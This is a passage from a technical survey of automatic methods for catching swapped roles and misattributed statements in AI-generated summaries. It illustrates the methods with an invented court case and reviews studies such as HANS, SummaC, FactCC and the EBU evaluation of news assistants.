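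|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries | 693 | 0.72 | 75.7% | 70.4% | 61.4% |
| Biographies | 1,109 | 0.78 | 82.4% | 78.0% | 72.5% |
| Answers from AI search engines | 1,296 | 0.67 | 79.2% | 76.3% | 68.5% |

Agreement was above 0.7 on two of the three sets. Pagnoni and colleagues measured 0.58 for whole sentences, and workers in an earlier project who marked individual faulty words reached only 0.35. The texts and tasks differ, but it makes sense that people agree more easily about one small question than about a sentence containing six. For 27% of the verbs and event nouns, some pairs were supported and others were not.

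The small questions also exposed errors that the word-marking project had missed. Cattan and colleagues' workers found an unsupported pair in 74 news summaries, ten of which the word-marking project's workers had passed. On review, seven of the ten were faulty, two were debatable and one had been flagged by mistake.

The detectors did worse than the people, though models newer than GPT-4o may do better. The question form seems to help. When the researchers turned the pairs into plain statements such as "John ate something", the balanced accuracy of another model, Gemma 2 9B, fell by 3 to 6 points. A small model did the rewriting, so some of that drop may come from its mistakes.

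Splitting a sentence into single links and checking each one separately can miss an inversion. Suppose that, in the source, the Board sued Norvik over the spill, and Norvik later sued the Board over an unpaid bill. The false output "Norvik sued the Board over the spill" gives the question-answer pairs "Who sued someone? Norvik", "Who did someone sue? the Board" and "Why did someone sue someone? over the spill". All three pass because the source supports each answer for at least one of the lawsuits.

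The logical notation that inspired QASemConsistency avoids this problem by giving each event its own symbol, so the two lawsuits would stay separate, but the questions omit that symbol. The human workers could see the full output beside the questions and might have noticed such an error, but the entailment models received only the source and one question-answer pair at a time. When a source describes actions in both directions, as reports of lawsuits, wars and elections often do, the checker should also test the complete statement.

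### Actions expressed as nouns

SRLScore builds its tuples from verbs, but English often expresses an action as a noun. If the source is "The Harbour Board sued Norvik Shipping", then "Norvik Shipping faces a lawsuit from the Harbour Board" is faithful, but its tuple has Norvik as the agent of "faces", so it scores 0 with exact matching. The inverted version, "The Harbour Board faces a lawsuit from Norvik Shipping", is false but scores 1/3, because the Board is the agent in both tuples.

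QASemConsistency covers some of these cases because its parser also writes questions for nouns such as "death" and "examination". For example, "the death of a man" yields "Who died? a man". Measured against human-written question-answer pairs, the parser had an F1 of 72.4 for nouns and 75.9 for verbs. These figures are generous, because an answer counted as correct if the words it shared with the human answer made up at least 30% of the words in the two combined. The method does not separate adjectives from their nouns. If a source describes John's damaged car as red and the output calls it blue, the method tests "What was damaged? John's blue car" as one unit.

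### Buying, selling and other paired verbs

PropBank numbers participants separately for each verb, so the agent is the seller for "sell" and the buyer for "buy". ARG2 is the other party in each case. For example, a program might check the source sentence "Norvik sold a tug to the Board" using exact matching after removing "to" and "from".

| Generated sentence | True? | Agent | Relation | Patient | ARG2 | Score |
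|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Board bought a tug from Norvik. | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| The Board sold a tug to Norvik. | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/4 |
| Norvik bought a tug from the Board. | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

The ranking is backwards. A program could avoid this as careful annotators do, by recording who handed over the tug and who received it, but it would need a list of paired verbs such as "buy" and "sell". QASemConsistency works without a list, but the model that judges "Who bought something? the Board" must treat the buyer as the person to whom someone sells.

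Ordinary synonyms cause a milder form of the same problem. Exact matching, like ROUGE, gives "dismissed" and "upheld" the same score (here 2/3) when the source says the judge "rejected" the Board's claim. Fan and colleagues suggest that software that distinguishes verb senses could help with pairs such as "resign" and "step down".

### Facts spread over several sentences

SRLScore compares each summary tuple with one source tuple at a time, and each source tuple comes from a single sentence. A true statement that combines two sentences may therefore have no good match. In the court case, Reis's testimony is in one sentence and "Tom Hale disputed this" is in the next. "Hale disputed Reis's testimony" is faithful, but no source tuple has Hale as agent and the testimony as patient, because the patient slot in Hale's tuple contains only "this". Fan and colleagues note that their test data suited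 the method, since many summaries copied their articles closely.

Cattan and colleagues test each question against the full source, so no single sentence has to match. But their questions cover only the links within an event, not those between events. For example, "John missed the train and arrived late" and "John arrived late and missed the train" produce the same pairs, even though cause and effect are reversed.

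### Labelling errors in long sentences

Long sentences contain more verbs, and the participants may be far from their verbs. "The company that the Board sued" and "the company that sued the Board" use the same words, so the labeller has to determine from word order whether the company sued or was sued. If it gets this wrong, every later comparison uses the wrong facts.

Small labelling errors add up when a rule fails a sentence over any mismatch. In the texts that Cattan and colleagues studied, a sentence produced 6.3 pairs on average. If a labeller gets each pair right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will label all six pairs of a typical sentence correctly only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). The rule could therefore raise a false alarm on up to about a quarter of correct sentences. Such a rule copies the human habit of failing a text over one mistake, but Fan and colleagues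 warn that their own score would need sufficiently accurate labels before it could do so.

Language models can also do the labelling. *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (2025) describes a system that prompts a model to label the participants and then check whether each label matches the participant's relation to the verb. The check may catch slips, but a model that misread the sentence could misread it again.

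### Whether any study isolates swapped roles

None of the studies of SRLScore, FineGrainFact, dependency arcs, FactGraph, AMRFact or QASemConsistency reports recall separately for swapped agents and patients. The test sets don't isolate these swaps either. The minimal pairs of Ma and colleagues cover seven types of error, none limited to swapped roles. *CONFIT* (2021), which studies summaries of conversations, quotes a real example in which a model wrote that Darlene asked Mohit about a test when Mohit had asked Darlene. But *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) would class that mistake as a "subject object error", a category that also covers missing, added or replaced participants.

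*Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (2020) did test name swaps within summaries, but with a different kind of score. BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in words deleted from the article. Swapping names within human-written summaries of CNN articles lowered the score for 50% of them and raised it for 37%. Because BLANC often rises when a summary becomes false, it is no use for finding inversions.

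The closest thing to a separate measurement comes from a translation study, *Fact over Fiction*. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) trained a neural network to mark the wrong words in English translations from Sinhala. A program created some of the errors by finding a verb's subject and object and swapping them, turning "The manager contacted the client" into "The client contacted the manager". The table gives F1 (from 0 to 1) by the kind of error the program introduced first.

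| Error | F1 |
|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.934 |
| Number changed | 0.933 |
| Name replaced by another | 0.916 |
| Sentence regenerated with random variation | 0.828 |
| Subject and object exchanged | 0.804 |

Exchanged roles were the hardest type to detect. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke give the expected reason, that the swapped words are all in the source and only their roles change. The 0.11 gap between replaced names and exchanged ones suggests that testing a checker on wrong names will overestimate how well it detects inversions.

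The figure for exchanged roles is shaky, though. Only 206 of the 15,000 examples began with an exchange, which leaves about 40 for the test. Many altered sentences also contained a second error of another type, so the score for exchanges partly reflects how well the network found those other errors. The network also used no role labels, so the experiment shows that exchanged roles are hard to detect, but not whether labelling roles would help.

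## Checking who is meant and who said it

Labelling roles in the Harbour Board source requires coreference resolution to replace "her" with Ana Reis's name. Attribution requires it too. News reports and transcripts often introduce a statement with just "he said" or "the company added", so a checker has to identify who is meant before it can determine whether a text credits the right person.

### Building chains of mentions

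A *mention* is any expression that refers to a person or thing, such as a name, a pronoun or a description like "the inspector". A coreference resolver first finds the mentions in a text. In a common design, it then goes through them in order and scores every earlier mention as a possible match. The option of starting a new chain always scores 0. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the score for linking mention *i* to option *j*, the probability of that link is

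P(*i* → *j*) = exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*i*, *k*))

where the sum covers every option *k*. Suppose "her" scores 4 with Ana Reis and −1 with the Board (both figures are invented), and the only other option is a new chain. The probability of Reis is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁻¹ + 1), or about 98%. The resolver learns its scores from texts in which people have marked the links, and it can draw on gender, grammar, distance and meaning.

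If "it" links to "the Board's", and "the Board's" links to "The Harbour Board", all three belong to the same *chain*. The source has four chains with more than one mention:

| Who or what | Mentions in the source |
|---|---|
| The Board | The Harbour Board; the Board; The Board's; the Board's; it |
| Norvik | Norvik Shipping; Norvik's; Norvik's |
| Reis | Norvik's engineer, Ana Reis; her |
| The testimony | that the Board had ignored her warning about a valve; this |

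A resolver that links only people and things leaves out the last row, so it can't tell what Hale disputed.

### When "her warning" becomes "his warning"

Suppose a summary reads "Tom Hale disputed that the Board had ignored his warning about a valve." The check has four steps:

1. Build the chains in the summary. "His" joins "Tom Hale".
2. Match each chain to a chain in the source, usually by name.
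3. Find the source passage that the summary restates, here "the Board had ignored her warning about a valve".
4. Compare the chains at the same point in both passages. The warning belongs to Hale in the summary and to Reis in the source, so the program flags the pronoun.

The pronoun changes in this example, so a careful reader might notice the error. If Norvik's engineer had been a man, the source and the summary would both say "his warning" but refer to different men, and only comparing the chains would reveal it.

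The check is less reliable on "Ana Reis told the court that the Board had ignored his warning." If the resolver classifies Ana as a woman, it should leave "his" unlinked, and the program can flag the pronoun. But if the resolver gives more weight to position than to gender, it will link "his" to Reis, and the program will miss the error. Descriptions can go wrong in the same way. "The Board had ignored the inspector's warning" never names Hale, so the program has to identify the inspector from the source.

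### Swapped names and false alarms

This check passes "Norvik sued the Board" even when the source says the Board sued Norvik. Each name refers to the right organisation and each coreference chain has a match in the source, but the chains don't record who sued whom. Catching the error requires comparing roles, with coreference supplying the names for any pronouns. Adding coreference to a role comparison can add little, as with SRLScore, where it helped on only one of three test sets.

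The resolver's mistakes are one reason for caution, because they can cause false alarms. In the source, the judge "rejected the Board's claim and ordered it to pay Norvik's costs". If the resolver links "it" to the claim instead of the Board, the program records the claim as the payer and flags the faithful sentence "The judge ordered the Board to pay Norvik's costs". A summary that copies the source's wording may not be flagged, because the resolver is likely to make the same mistake in both texts, and the two readings will then match. These false alarms should therefore mostly affect accurate rewording.

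A wrong link can also hide errors. If it joins a mention of Norvik to the Board's chain, the program treats the two organisations as one and misses any swap between them.

A language model can look for reference errors without building explicit chains. Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *What's Wrong?*, tested GPT-4 Turbo on 200 automatic meeting summaries, most of them by older models. People had labelled the summaries for nine types of error. One type, coreference, covers unresolved references, misattributed statements and missing mentions. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo was right about whether a summary had a coreference error.

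| Set-up | Yes or no only | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt for all nine types | 76.0% | 63.0% |
| A separate prompt for each type | 85.0% | 91.5% |

Only 19% of the summaries had a coreference error, so a program that never reported one would be right 81% of the time. Both versions of the single prompt did worse. The best set-up made 17 mistakes, and the published percentages imply that none were on the 31 summaries with no errors of any type. Kirstein and colleagues found that its false alarms typically came from loosely structured meetings in which several people said similar things.

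The same researchers later measured balanced accuracy instead. In *Is my Meeting Summary Good?*, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024) report that GPT-4o scored 85.3% on coreference errors when it judged a summary in one step, and 89.0% when it first listed possible errors, then rated how serious each one was, and then gave a score. If the revised data still contained about 38 coreference errors, catching three more would account for the whole gain.

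### Who said what in a conversation

Kirstein and colleagues' error class mixes misattributed statements with other faults. *DIAL-SUMMER* puts misattributed statements in a separate class. Its test material consists of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each with at least four turns. After the researchers discarded a few poor items, they had 192 summaries with 835 sentences. Claimant inversions are unusually easy to isolate in this material because each conversation has only two speakers, so a summary that misattributes a remark almost always credits it to the other speaker.

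Two of their ten error classes, speaker misattribution and viewpoint distortion, concern attribution. In an example of misattribution, the person calls a recipe "very yummy", but the summary attributes this opinion to the assistant. Viewpoint distortion presents a speaker's claim as fact. If the assistant says it is looking up a recipe, the summary should not state that it did, because the conversation doesn't show whether the search took place. Viewpoint distortion omits an attribution rather than inverting one, but it can do similar harm when the statement is false.

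In-house annotators with experience of dialogue summaries labelled the errors. Two of them checked every summary for each class of error. The researchers settled any disagreements but published no figure for how often the two annotators agreed.

Viewpoint distortion appeared in 20.8% of the summaries. Speaker misattribution appeared in at most 24%, the share with either this error or turns in the wrong order. These rates are high for such short, simple conversations, although the summarizer is no longer current. Viewpoint distortion tended to come at the start of a summary, because people often began the conversation by explaining why they were asking, and the summary repeated their explanation as fact. Misattributions were mostly in the middle.

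The researchers then asked four model judges to check each sentence for one class of error at a time. The prompt included a definition and worked examples, and each verdict combined five runs. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Misattribution, by summary | Misattribution, by sentence | Viewpoint distortion, by summary | Viewpoint distortion, by sentence |
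|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 70% | 78% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 69% | 57% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 66% | 52% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59% | 56% | 57% | 64% |

Even the best result for misattribution leaves many errors undetected. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 73% that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct summaries would catch 56% of the faulty ones. Newer models may do better. Some of the shortfall may also come from debatable labels, but it is hard to say how much without a figure for annotator agreement.

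On viewpoint distortion, every judge did worse on whole summaries than on single sentences, probably because one flagged sentence was enough to flag the summary. If a judge wrongly flags 20% of correct sentences, it will wrongly flag 59% of correct four-sentence summaries (1 − 0.8⁴). A reviewer should therefore look at the flagged sentences and not rely on a verdict for the whole text.

*DIAL-SUMMER* treats viewpoint distortion as a subjective error, harmless in a summary of casual chat but serious in a summary of a conversation between a bank and its client. Whoever sets up a check should decide in advance whether to count it as an error.

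### Meetings with the wrong name in the transcript

A meeting summary usually starts from an automatic transcript, which can be wrong about who spoke. In a typical system, software splits the audio into segments, compares each voice with a short sample from every participant, and labels the segment with the closest match. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Rosa, who says that the team should consider the risk of overfitting. The software labels the sentence as Sara's, and the summary credits Sara with the point. Comparing the summary with the transcript can't reveal the error, because the summary is faithful to the transcript.

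In one meeting from AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, a participant offered to explain some code, a second said "Yeah", and a third asked whether the first had annotated the code nicely. The first replied that it currently had "a load of rubbish" in it. Google's speech recognition merged all four turns into one segment, which the voice-matching model attributed to the second participant. A summary could then report that she had criticised the code, when she had only said "Yeah".

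He and colleagues built a system that shows participants a running summary, which they can correct aloud by saying, for example, that Rosa, not Sara, mentioned overfitting. A language model then finds the sentence in the transcript and changes the name, and the system stores the corrected speech as a new voice sample. On AMI recordings, this reduced speaker-confusion error by 53%. However, the corrections came from a language model that had the true transcript, and real participants may be too busy talking to notice a wrong name. The researchers also found that strong models made subtle mistakes even when summarizing a correct transcript, so fixing the labels removes only one source of error.

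A good summary does not prove that the transcript was right. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the quality of meeting summaries can be only weakly related to that of the transcripts. On one set of office meetings, some transcription systems with error rates above 50% led to summaries roughly as good as those from the best systems, whose error rates were around 11%. The error rate counts words attributed to the wrong speaker as well as misheard words. A language model can often repair a misheard word from context, but context helps much less with a wrong name, since either Sara or Rosa could have mentioned overfitting. When it matters who said something, the reviewer should listen to the recording or ask the people involved.

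### Attribution in answers about the news

Assistants that answer questions about the news face a similar task, because they must report who said what across several articles. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest evaluations of such answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists evaluated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and rated an issue as significant if it could materially mislead the user.

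| Type of problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Context | 14% |
| Separating opinion from fact | 6% |

The 45% covers far more than inversions. It includes answers with no links to their sources and outdated answers, such as ChatGPT's statement in May 2025 that Francis, who had died in April, was still the pope. Two narrower figures come closer to measuring claimant inversions. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote, 12% had a significant problem with the quote's accuracy, but this includes invented and altered words as well as wrong speakers. The 6% for opinion and fact includes both views credited to the wrong person or group and opinions that an assistant presented as fact.

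The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so the EBU could compare the BBC's results over time. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237, so allowing for sampling error alone, the true fall could be anywhere from about 6 to 22 percentage points. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which makes the improvement more impressive if the paid versions were better. But the questions and some definitions also changed. Problems with separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, while problems with accuracy fell only from 31% to 25%.

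These figures describe assistants as they were in mid-2025, and the assistants have changed a great deal since. A year later, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the figures in its coverage of an EBU event in Geneva.

The classes of error have aged better than the rates. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the problems that the journalists found, and three of its classes are relevant here:

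| Class | Example | Inversion? |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading speaker attribution | ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a quote from Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister. The article it cited named her correctly. | Claimant |
| Misleading attribution of opinion | Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with a researcher's claim that climate change had raised the risk of fires around Los Angeles. | Claimant, if the publisher counts as a party |
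| Incorrect entities and relations | Perplexity stated that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years, although he was prime minister for four of them. | No |

A role inversion would probably belong in the last of these classes, but neither of the toolkit's examples of that class is a role inversion. One of them confuses the Persian Gulf with the Gulf of Mexico.

The study's questions may have encouraged assistants to credit views to broadcasters, because each one began by asking them to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to its articles. Journalists found an incorrect or unverifiable claim about sources in 54% of Gemini's answers, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. People who don't ask for a particular outlet may see fewer errors of this kind.

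### Checking a quote or a reported view

A reviewer with the source at hand can check attributions one at a time in three steps.

1. Find the words. Search the source for a distinctive run of four or five words. If that fails, try a number or an unusual noun, because an altered quote often keeps these. Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000" to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000", and a search for "£8,000" would have found the original. For a paraphrased view, search for its subject and read every passage that mentions it. If nothing in the source matches, the statement is unsupported, and there is no need to go on.

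2. Find the nearest speaker. This means the person whom the grammar makes the speaker, who is not always the person named closest to the words. In the Harbour Board source, the name closest to "had ignored her warning" is the Board, but Reis is the one who "told the court". If the speaker is a pronoun, trace it back to a name. If a quote runs over several paragraphs, go back to where it begins. This step would have exposed the error about Zelensky.

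3. Confirm who endorses the words. A speaker may be repeating someone else's view, as a judge does when setting out one side's argument. Keep going until you reach the person who puts the view forward as their own, and read the next few sentences for a denial. In the Los Angeles case, ZDF published the claim, but the researcher was the one who made it. A view credited to the right person can still be reversed, which needs a separate check.

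The table applies these steps to four statements about the court case.

| Generated statement | In the source? | Speaker | Who endorses it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale testified that the Board had ignored a warning. | Yes | Reis | Reis; Hale disputes it | Claimant inversion |
| The court found that the Board had ignored a warning. | Yes | Reis | Reis; the court only heard it | Claimant inversion |
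| The Board had ignored a warning. | Yes | Reis | Reis | Missing attribution |
| Reis called the Board reckless. | No | – | – | Unsupported |

When a sentence combines several claims, each one needs its own check. When asked why Ukraine couldn't join NATO, Perplexity answered that a country at war cannot join and that the prospect of membership was a reason for the invasion. Opposing sides hold these two positions, but the answer did not make clear which side held which. A reviewer who traced only one claim would miss that the other came from the opposing side.

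## Checking with entailment models

An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates whether the first makes the second true. In a faithfulness check, the first text is the source or a passage from it, and the second is a generated statement. The classifier produces three scores, *e* for entailment, *c* for contradiction and *n* for neither, and converts them into probabilities:

P(entailment) = exp(*e*) / (exp(*e*) + exp(*c*) + exp(*n*))

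Suppose the model is given the Harbour Board source and the statement "The judge upheld the Board's claim", and produces scores of −1 for entailment, 3 for contradiction and 1 for neutral (invented figures). These scores convert to probabilities of about 2% for entailment and 87% for contradiction. The checker passes a statement only if its entailment probability exceeds a cut-off, often 50%.

In principle, this one rule rejects all four kinds of inversion, because a source does not entail the reverse of what it reports. It also doesn't need a list of paired verbs such as "buy" and "sell". But the cut-off has to apply to entailment, not contradiction, because a role inversion may not strictly contradict its source. For that reason, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) merged "contradiction" and "neither" into a single label in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*.

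### The word-overlap shortcut

McCoy and colleagues suspected that classifiers scored well without working out who did what. Most of these models were trained on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs labeled by crowd workers. They counted 2,419 pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, and 89% of those were labeled entailment. A model that accepts any statement made of the source's words would therefore rarely be wrong on such pairs. About half of the exceptions had a "not" in the first sentence only, so a second crude rule would handle those.

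To expose the shortcut, the researchers built a test set called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 examples of each. Half the templates produce true statements and half produce false ones, and nearly all the words in each statement come from the first sentence. They chose nouns that could plausibly fill either role, so general knowledge gives no help. BERT, the strongest of the four models they tested, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS its results split almost entirely by whether the right answer was "yes":

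| First sentence | Statement | Does it follow? | BERT correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Yes | 100% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | No | 0% |
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | No | 0% |
| The president remembered that the actors performed. | The actors performed. | Yes | 99% |
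| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | No | 22% |

The second and third rows are role inversions, and BERT accepted nearly all of them. The last row matters for attribution because a model that makes this mistake will also accept "The Board had ignored a warning" as fact when the source only reports that Reis said so.

Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on true and false statements, so they were not using BERT's shortcut.

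McCoy and colleagues attributed the failure mostly to the training data, because other tests had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects. This is consistent with Denning and colleagues' finding of role information in an attention head. BERT could extract the roles, but training on MNLI did little to make it use them.

In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found the same weakness in a related task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Their program rearranged the words of a real sentence, kept only versions that a language model rated as natural, and passed them to people who fixed or rejected bad ones. A typical pair is "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Five people then judged whether each pair matched in meaning. The researchers also translated sentences into German and back to get true paraphrases with a different word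 order.

After training on ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora, BERT correctly judged whether the two questions matched in meaning for 90.5% of such pairs, but for only 33.5% of pairs with rearranged words. About 31% of the rearranged pairs do match in meaning, so a program that labeled every pair a match would have been nearly as accurate.

### What training on swapped sentences repaired

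Both groups then added examples of the problem to the training data. Adding about 12,000 rearranged pairs raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS questions from 33.5% to 85.0% without lowering its accuracy on ordinary questions. Rejecting every pair would score 69%, so the improvement is real but smaller than that increase suggests. A model that ignores word order only went from 29% to 30%, because it cannot represent the differences between the rearranged sentences.

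The improvement carried over only partly to other text. Zhang and colleagues trained another model, DIIN, on the rearranged questions and tested it on Wikipedia sentences. It scored 70.5 on a ranking measure where 100 is perfect, compared with 46.0 when trained without any rearranged pairs and 92.9 when trained with rearranged Wikipedia sentences.

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples made from the HANS templates to the MNLI training data, increasing its size by about 8%, and BERT then scored 100% on HANS. To find out whether BERT had merely memorised the templates, they retrained it without some of them and tested it on the ones they had left out.

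| Left out of training | Example | Right answer | BERT correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged subject and object | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | No | 100% |
| False readings of passives | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | No | 0% |
| True readings of passives | The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | Yes | 0% |
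| Claims after "said that" | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | No | 98% |
| Facts after "remembered that" | The president remembered that the actors performed. → The actors performed. | Yes | 43% |

The first row is encouraging for detecting role inversions, because BERT rejected simple exchanges that it had not been trained on. The results for passives call for caution. Each of those two runs left one kind of passive out of training and kept the other, so BERT apparently learned to accept all passives in the first run and to reject them all in the second. The last two rows come from a single run, in which BERT became more likely to reject reported claims but also many statements that do follow.

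The extra training also helped with comparisons, which HANS does not contain. When the two sides of a comparison were swapped, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

### From sentence pairs to whole articles

Checking a summary requires more than comparing two sentences, and the first attempts went badly. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019), Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues used entailment models to score several candidate summaries of the same article and chose the one with the highest score. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues later wrote in *SUMMAC* that this may have increased errors.

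An easier test from the same project suggests why. Given one article sentence, a correct claim and an incorrect claim, the models scored the incorrect claim higher in 32% to 43% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidate summaries can make such errors worse, because a false summary that fits the model's shortcut will tend to score highest.

FactCC, the checker from *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, instead used about a million training examples that a program made from single sentences in CNN and Daily Mail articles. Correct examples were the original sentences and versions translated into another language and back. For incorrect ones, the program replaced a name, number or pronoun, or added or removed a "not". BERT then learned to classify each sentence as correct or incorrect, with both the sentence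 and the article as input.

| Balanced accuracy | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on MNLI | 51.4% | 59.9% |
| FactCC | 72.7% | 54.1% |

FactCC did much better on summaries that stay close to the article's wording than on XSum, whose summaries reword the article heavily. The name "swaps" in its training data replace one name with another, as when "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux", so FactCC had no training examples in which two parties exchange places.

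FactCC did catch at least one related error. An article reported that the publicist Angela Moore said the singer B.B. King was back home, enjoying time with his grandchildren. The summary said that Moore was home with "his grandchildren". The mismatch between "his" and a woman's name may have made the error easier to detect.

This training did not remove the overlap shortcut. In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) grouped FactCC's test summaries by how much they copied from the article. A model trained on MNLI and FactCC's examples scored near 50% balanced accuracy on the group that copied most, mostly because it accepted false summaries. A role inversion copies nearly all its wording from the article, so it belongs in this group.

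Utama and colleagues trained a language model to write more natural false summaries. It received a summary with gaps and a shuffled list of people, things and actions from the article, and filled the gaps with the wrong ones. It changed a summary in which two Pennsylvania judges had pleaded guilty to federal fraud charges into one in which many of the children face the charges. Adding 100,000 examples, half of them false, raised the average score across four test sets to 74.2, compared with 69.0 for the same number from FactCC. Leaving out the false summaries made from the article's own content lowered the score by 5.0 points, and leaving out those with invented content lowered it by 2.2. Utama and colleagues do not give a separate result for exchanged roles.

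### A score for every pair of sentences

SummaC, a checker that Laban and colleagues published in 2022, uses an ordinary entailment model but compares individual sentences instead of whole texts. In one of their examples, the model gave a 0.91 probability that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although the document did not support the third sentence. When the same model compared that sentence with each document sentence separately, the probability of entailment was never above 0.04.

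SummaC therefore scores every source sentence against every summary sentence. If *Eᵢⱼ* is the probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, and the summary has *N* sentences, its simpler version computes

score = (1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *Eᵢⱼ*

It finds the best support for each summary sentence and averages the results. The table shows this method applied to three statements about the Harbour Board case, with invented probabilities.

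| Source sentence | The Harbour Board sued Norvik Shipping. | Hale disputed Reis's testimony. | The judge upheld the Board's claim. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Board sued Norvik over a spill. | **0.98** | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2. Reis told the court about her warning. | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 3. Tom Hale disputed this. | 0.01 | **0.30** | 0.01 |
| 4. The judge rejected the Board's claim. | 0.04 | 0.02 | **0.03** |

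(The row labels shorten the source's sentences.) The best scores are 0.98, 0.30 and 0.03, which average 0.44. The outcome inversion is clear in its column but not in the average, so a reviewer should look at the separate scores, as with SRLScore.

Taking the highest score also means that a single wrong match can pass a false statement. A model with the overlap shortcut may return 0.97 when it compares "Norvik Shipping sued the Harbour Board" with sentence 1, and the low scores from the other three sentences then make no difference. A longer source makes a wrong match more likely. Suppose each unrelated source sentence has an independent 1% chance of wrongly supporting a false statement. With 33 sentences, the average length of the articles in FactCC's test set, the chance of at least one wrong match is 28% (1 − 0.99³³).

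A second version of SummaC reduces this risk by using the distribution of all the scores for a summary sentence instead of only the highest score. Its balanced accuracy across six test sets was 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simpler version.

How much the splitting itself contributes depends on the model. These figures are for the simpler version:

| What the model compares | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
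|---|---|---|
| Whole article with whole summary | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole article with each summary sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Two-sentence blocks with each summary sentence | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Each article sentence with each summary sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting text into sentences raised the score of the model trained only on MNLI from near chance to a usable level, but made almost no difference for the model also trained on VitaminC, another entailment dataset. Laban and colleagues still recommend comparing single sentences, but anyone with a newer model should measure whether that helps, because splitting has drawbacks.

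### Pronouns cut off from their names

The middle column of the matrix shows a drawback that SRLScore also has. "Hale disputed Reis's testimony" is true but draws on sentences 2 and 3 together, so the checker raises a false alarm. Two-sentence blocks would not help, because SummaC's blocks don't overlap. Sentences 1 and 2 form one block and sentences 3 and 4 form the next, so sentences 2 and 3 are still separated.

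Splitting the summary can also hide an error. For example, a summary might read "Tom Hale is the Board's inspector. This witness told the court that the Board had ignored a warning about a valve." Readers will take the witness to be Hale, which makes the second sentence a claimant inversion. But both sentences pass when a checker tests them separately. The second doesn't name Hale, and sentence 2 of the source supports it because Reis was a witness who told the court this.

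FactCC checked each summary sentence separately against the whole article, and its researchers found that it had trouble with incorrect references. Replacing "this witness" with "Tom Hale" before splitting the text is safer, provided the replacement is correct.

### Longer passages: AlignScore and MiniCheck

AlignScore (2023) compares each summary sentence with longer passages. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, takes the highest chunk score for each summary sentence and averages those scores, much as SummaC does. The Harbour Board source would fit easily into one chunk, so "this" would stay with the testimony it refers to. But AlignScore still checks the summary one sentence at a time, so the statement about "this witness" could pass as before.

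AlignScore also uses broader training data. Its model, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, was trained on datasets for seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, fact verification and paraphrase. Some of these datasets label a pair as aligned or not, some use the three entailment labels, and others give a score from 0 to 1. More varied data may weaken the overlap shortcut, but only if it contains enough false statements that reuse the source's own words.

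MiniCheck is a small model trained to decide whether a document supports a claim. It can check the sentences of a text directly, without a language model to break them up first. Its developers also assembled LLM-AggreFact.

### When the checker never reads the relevant passage

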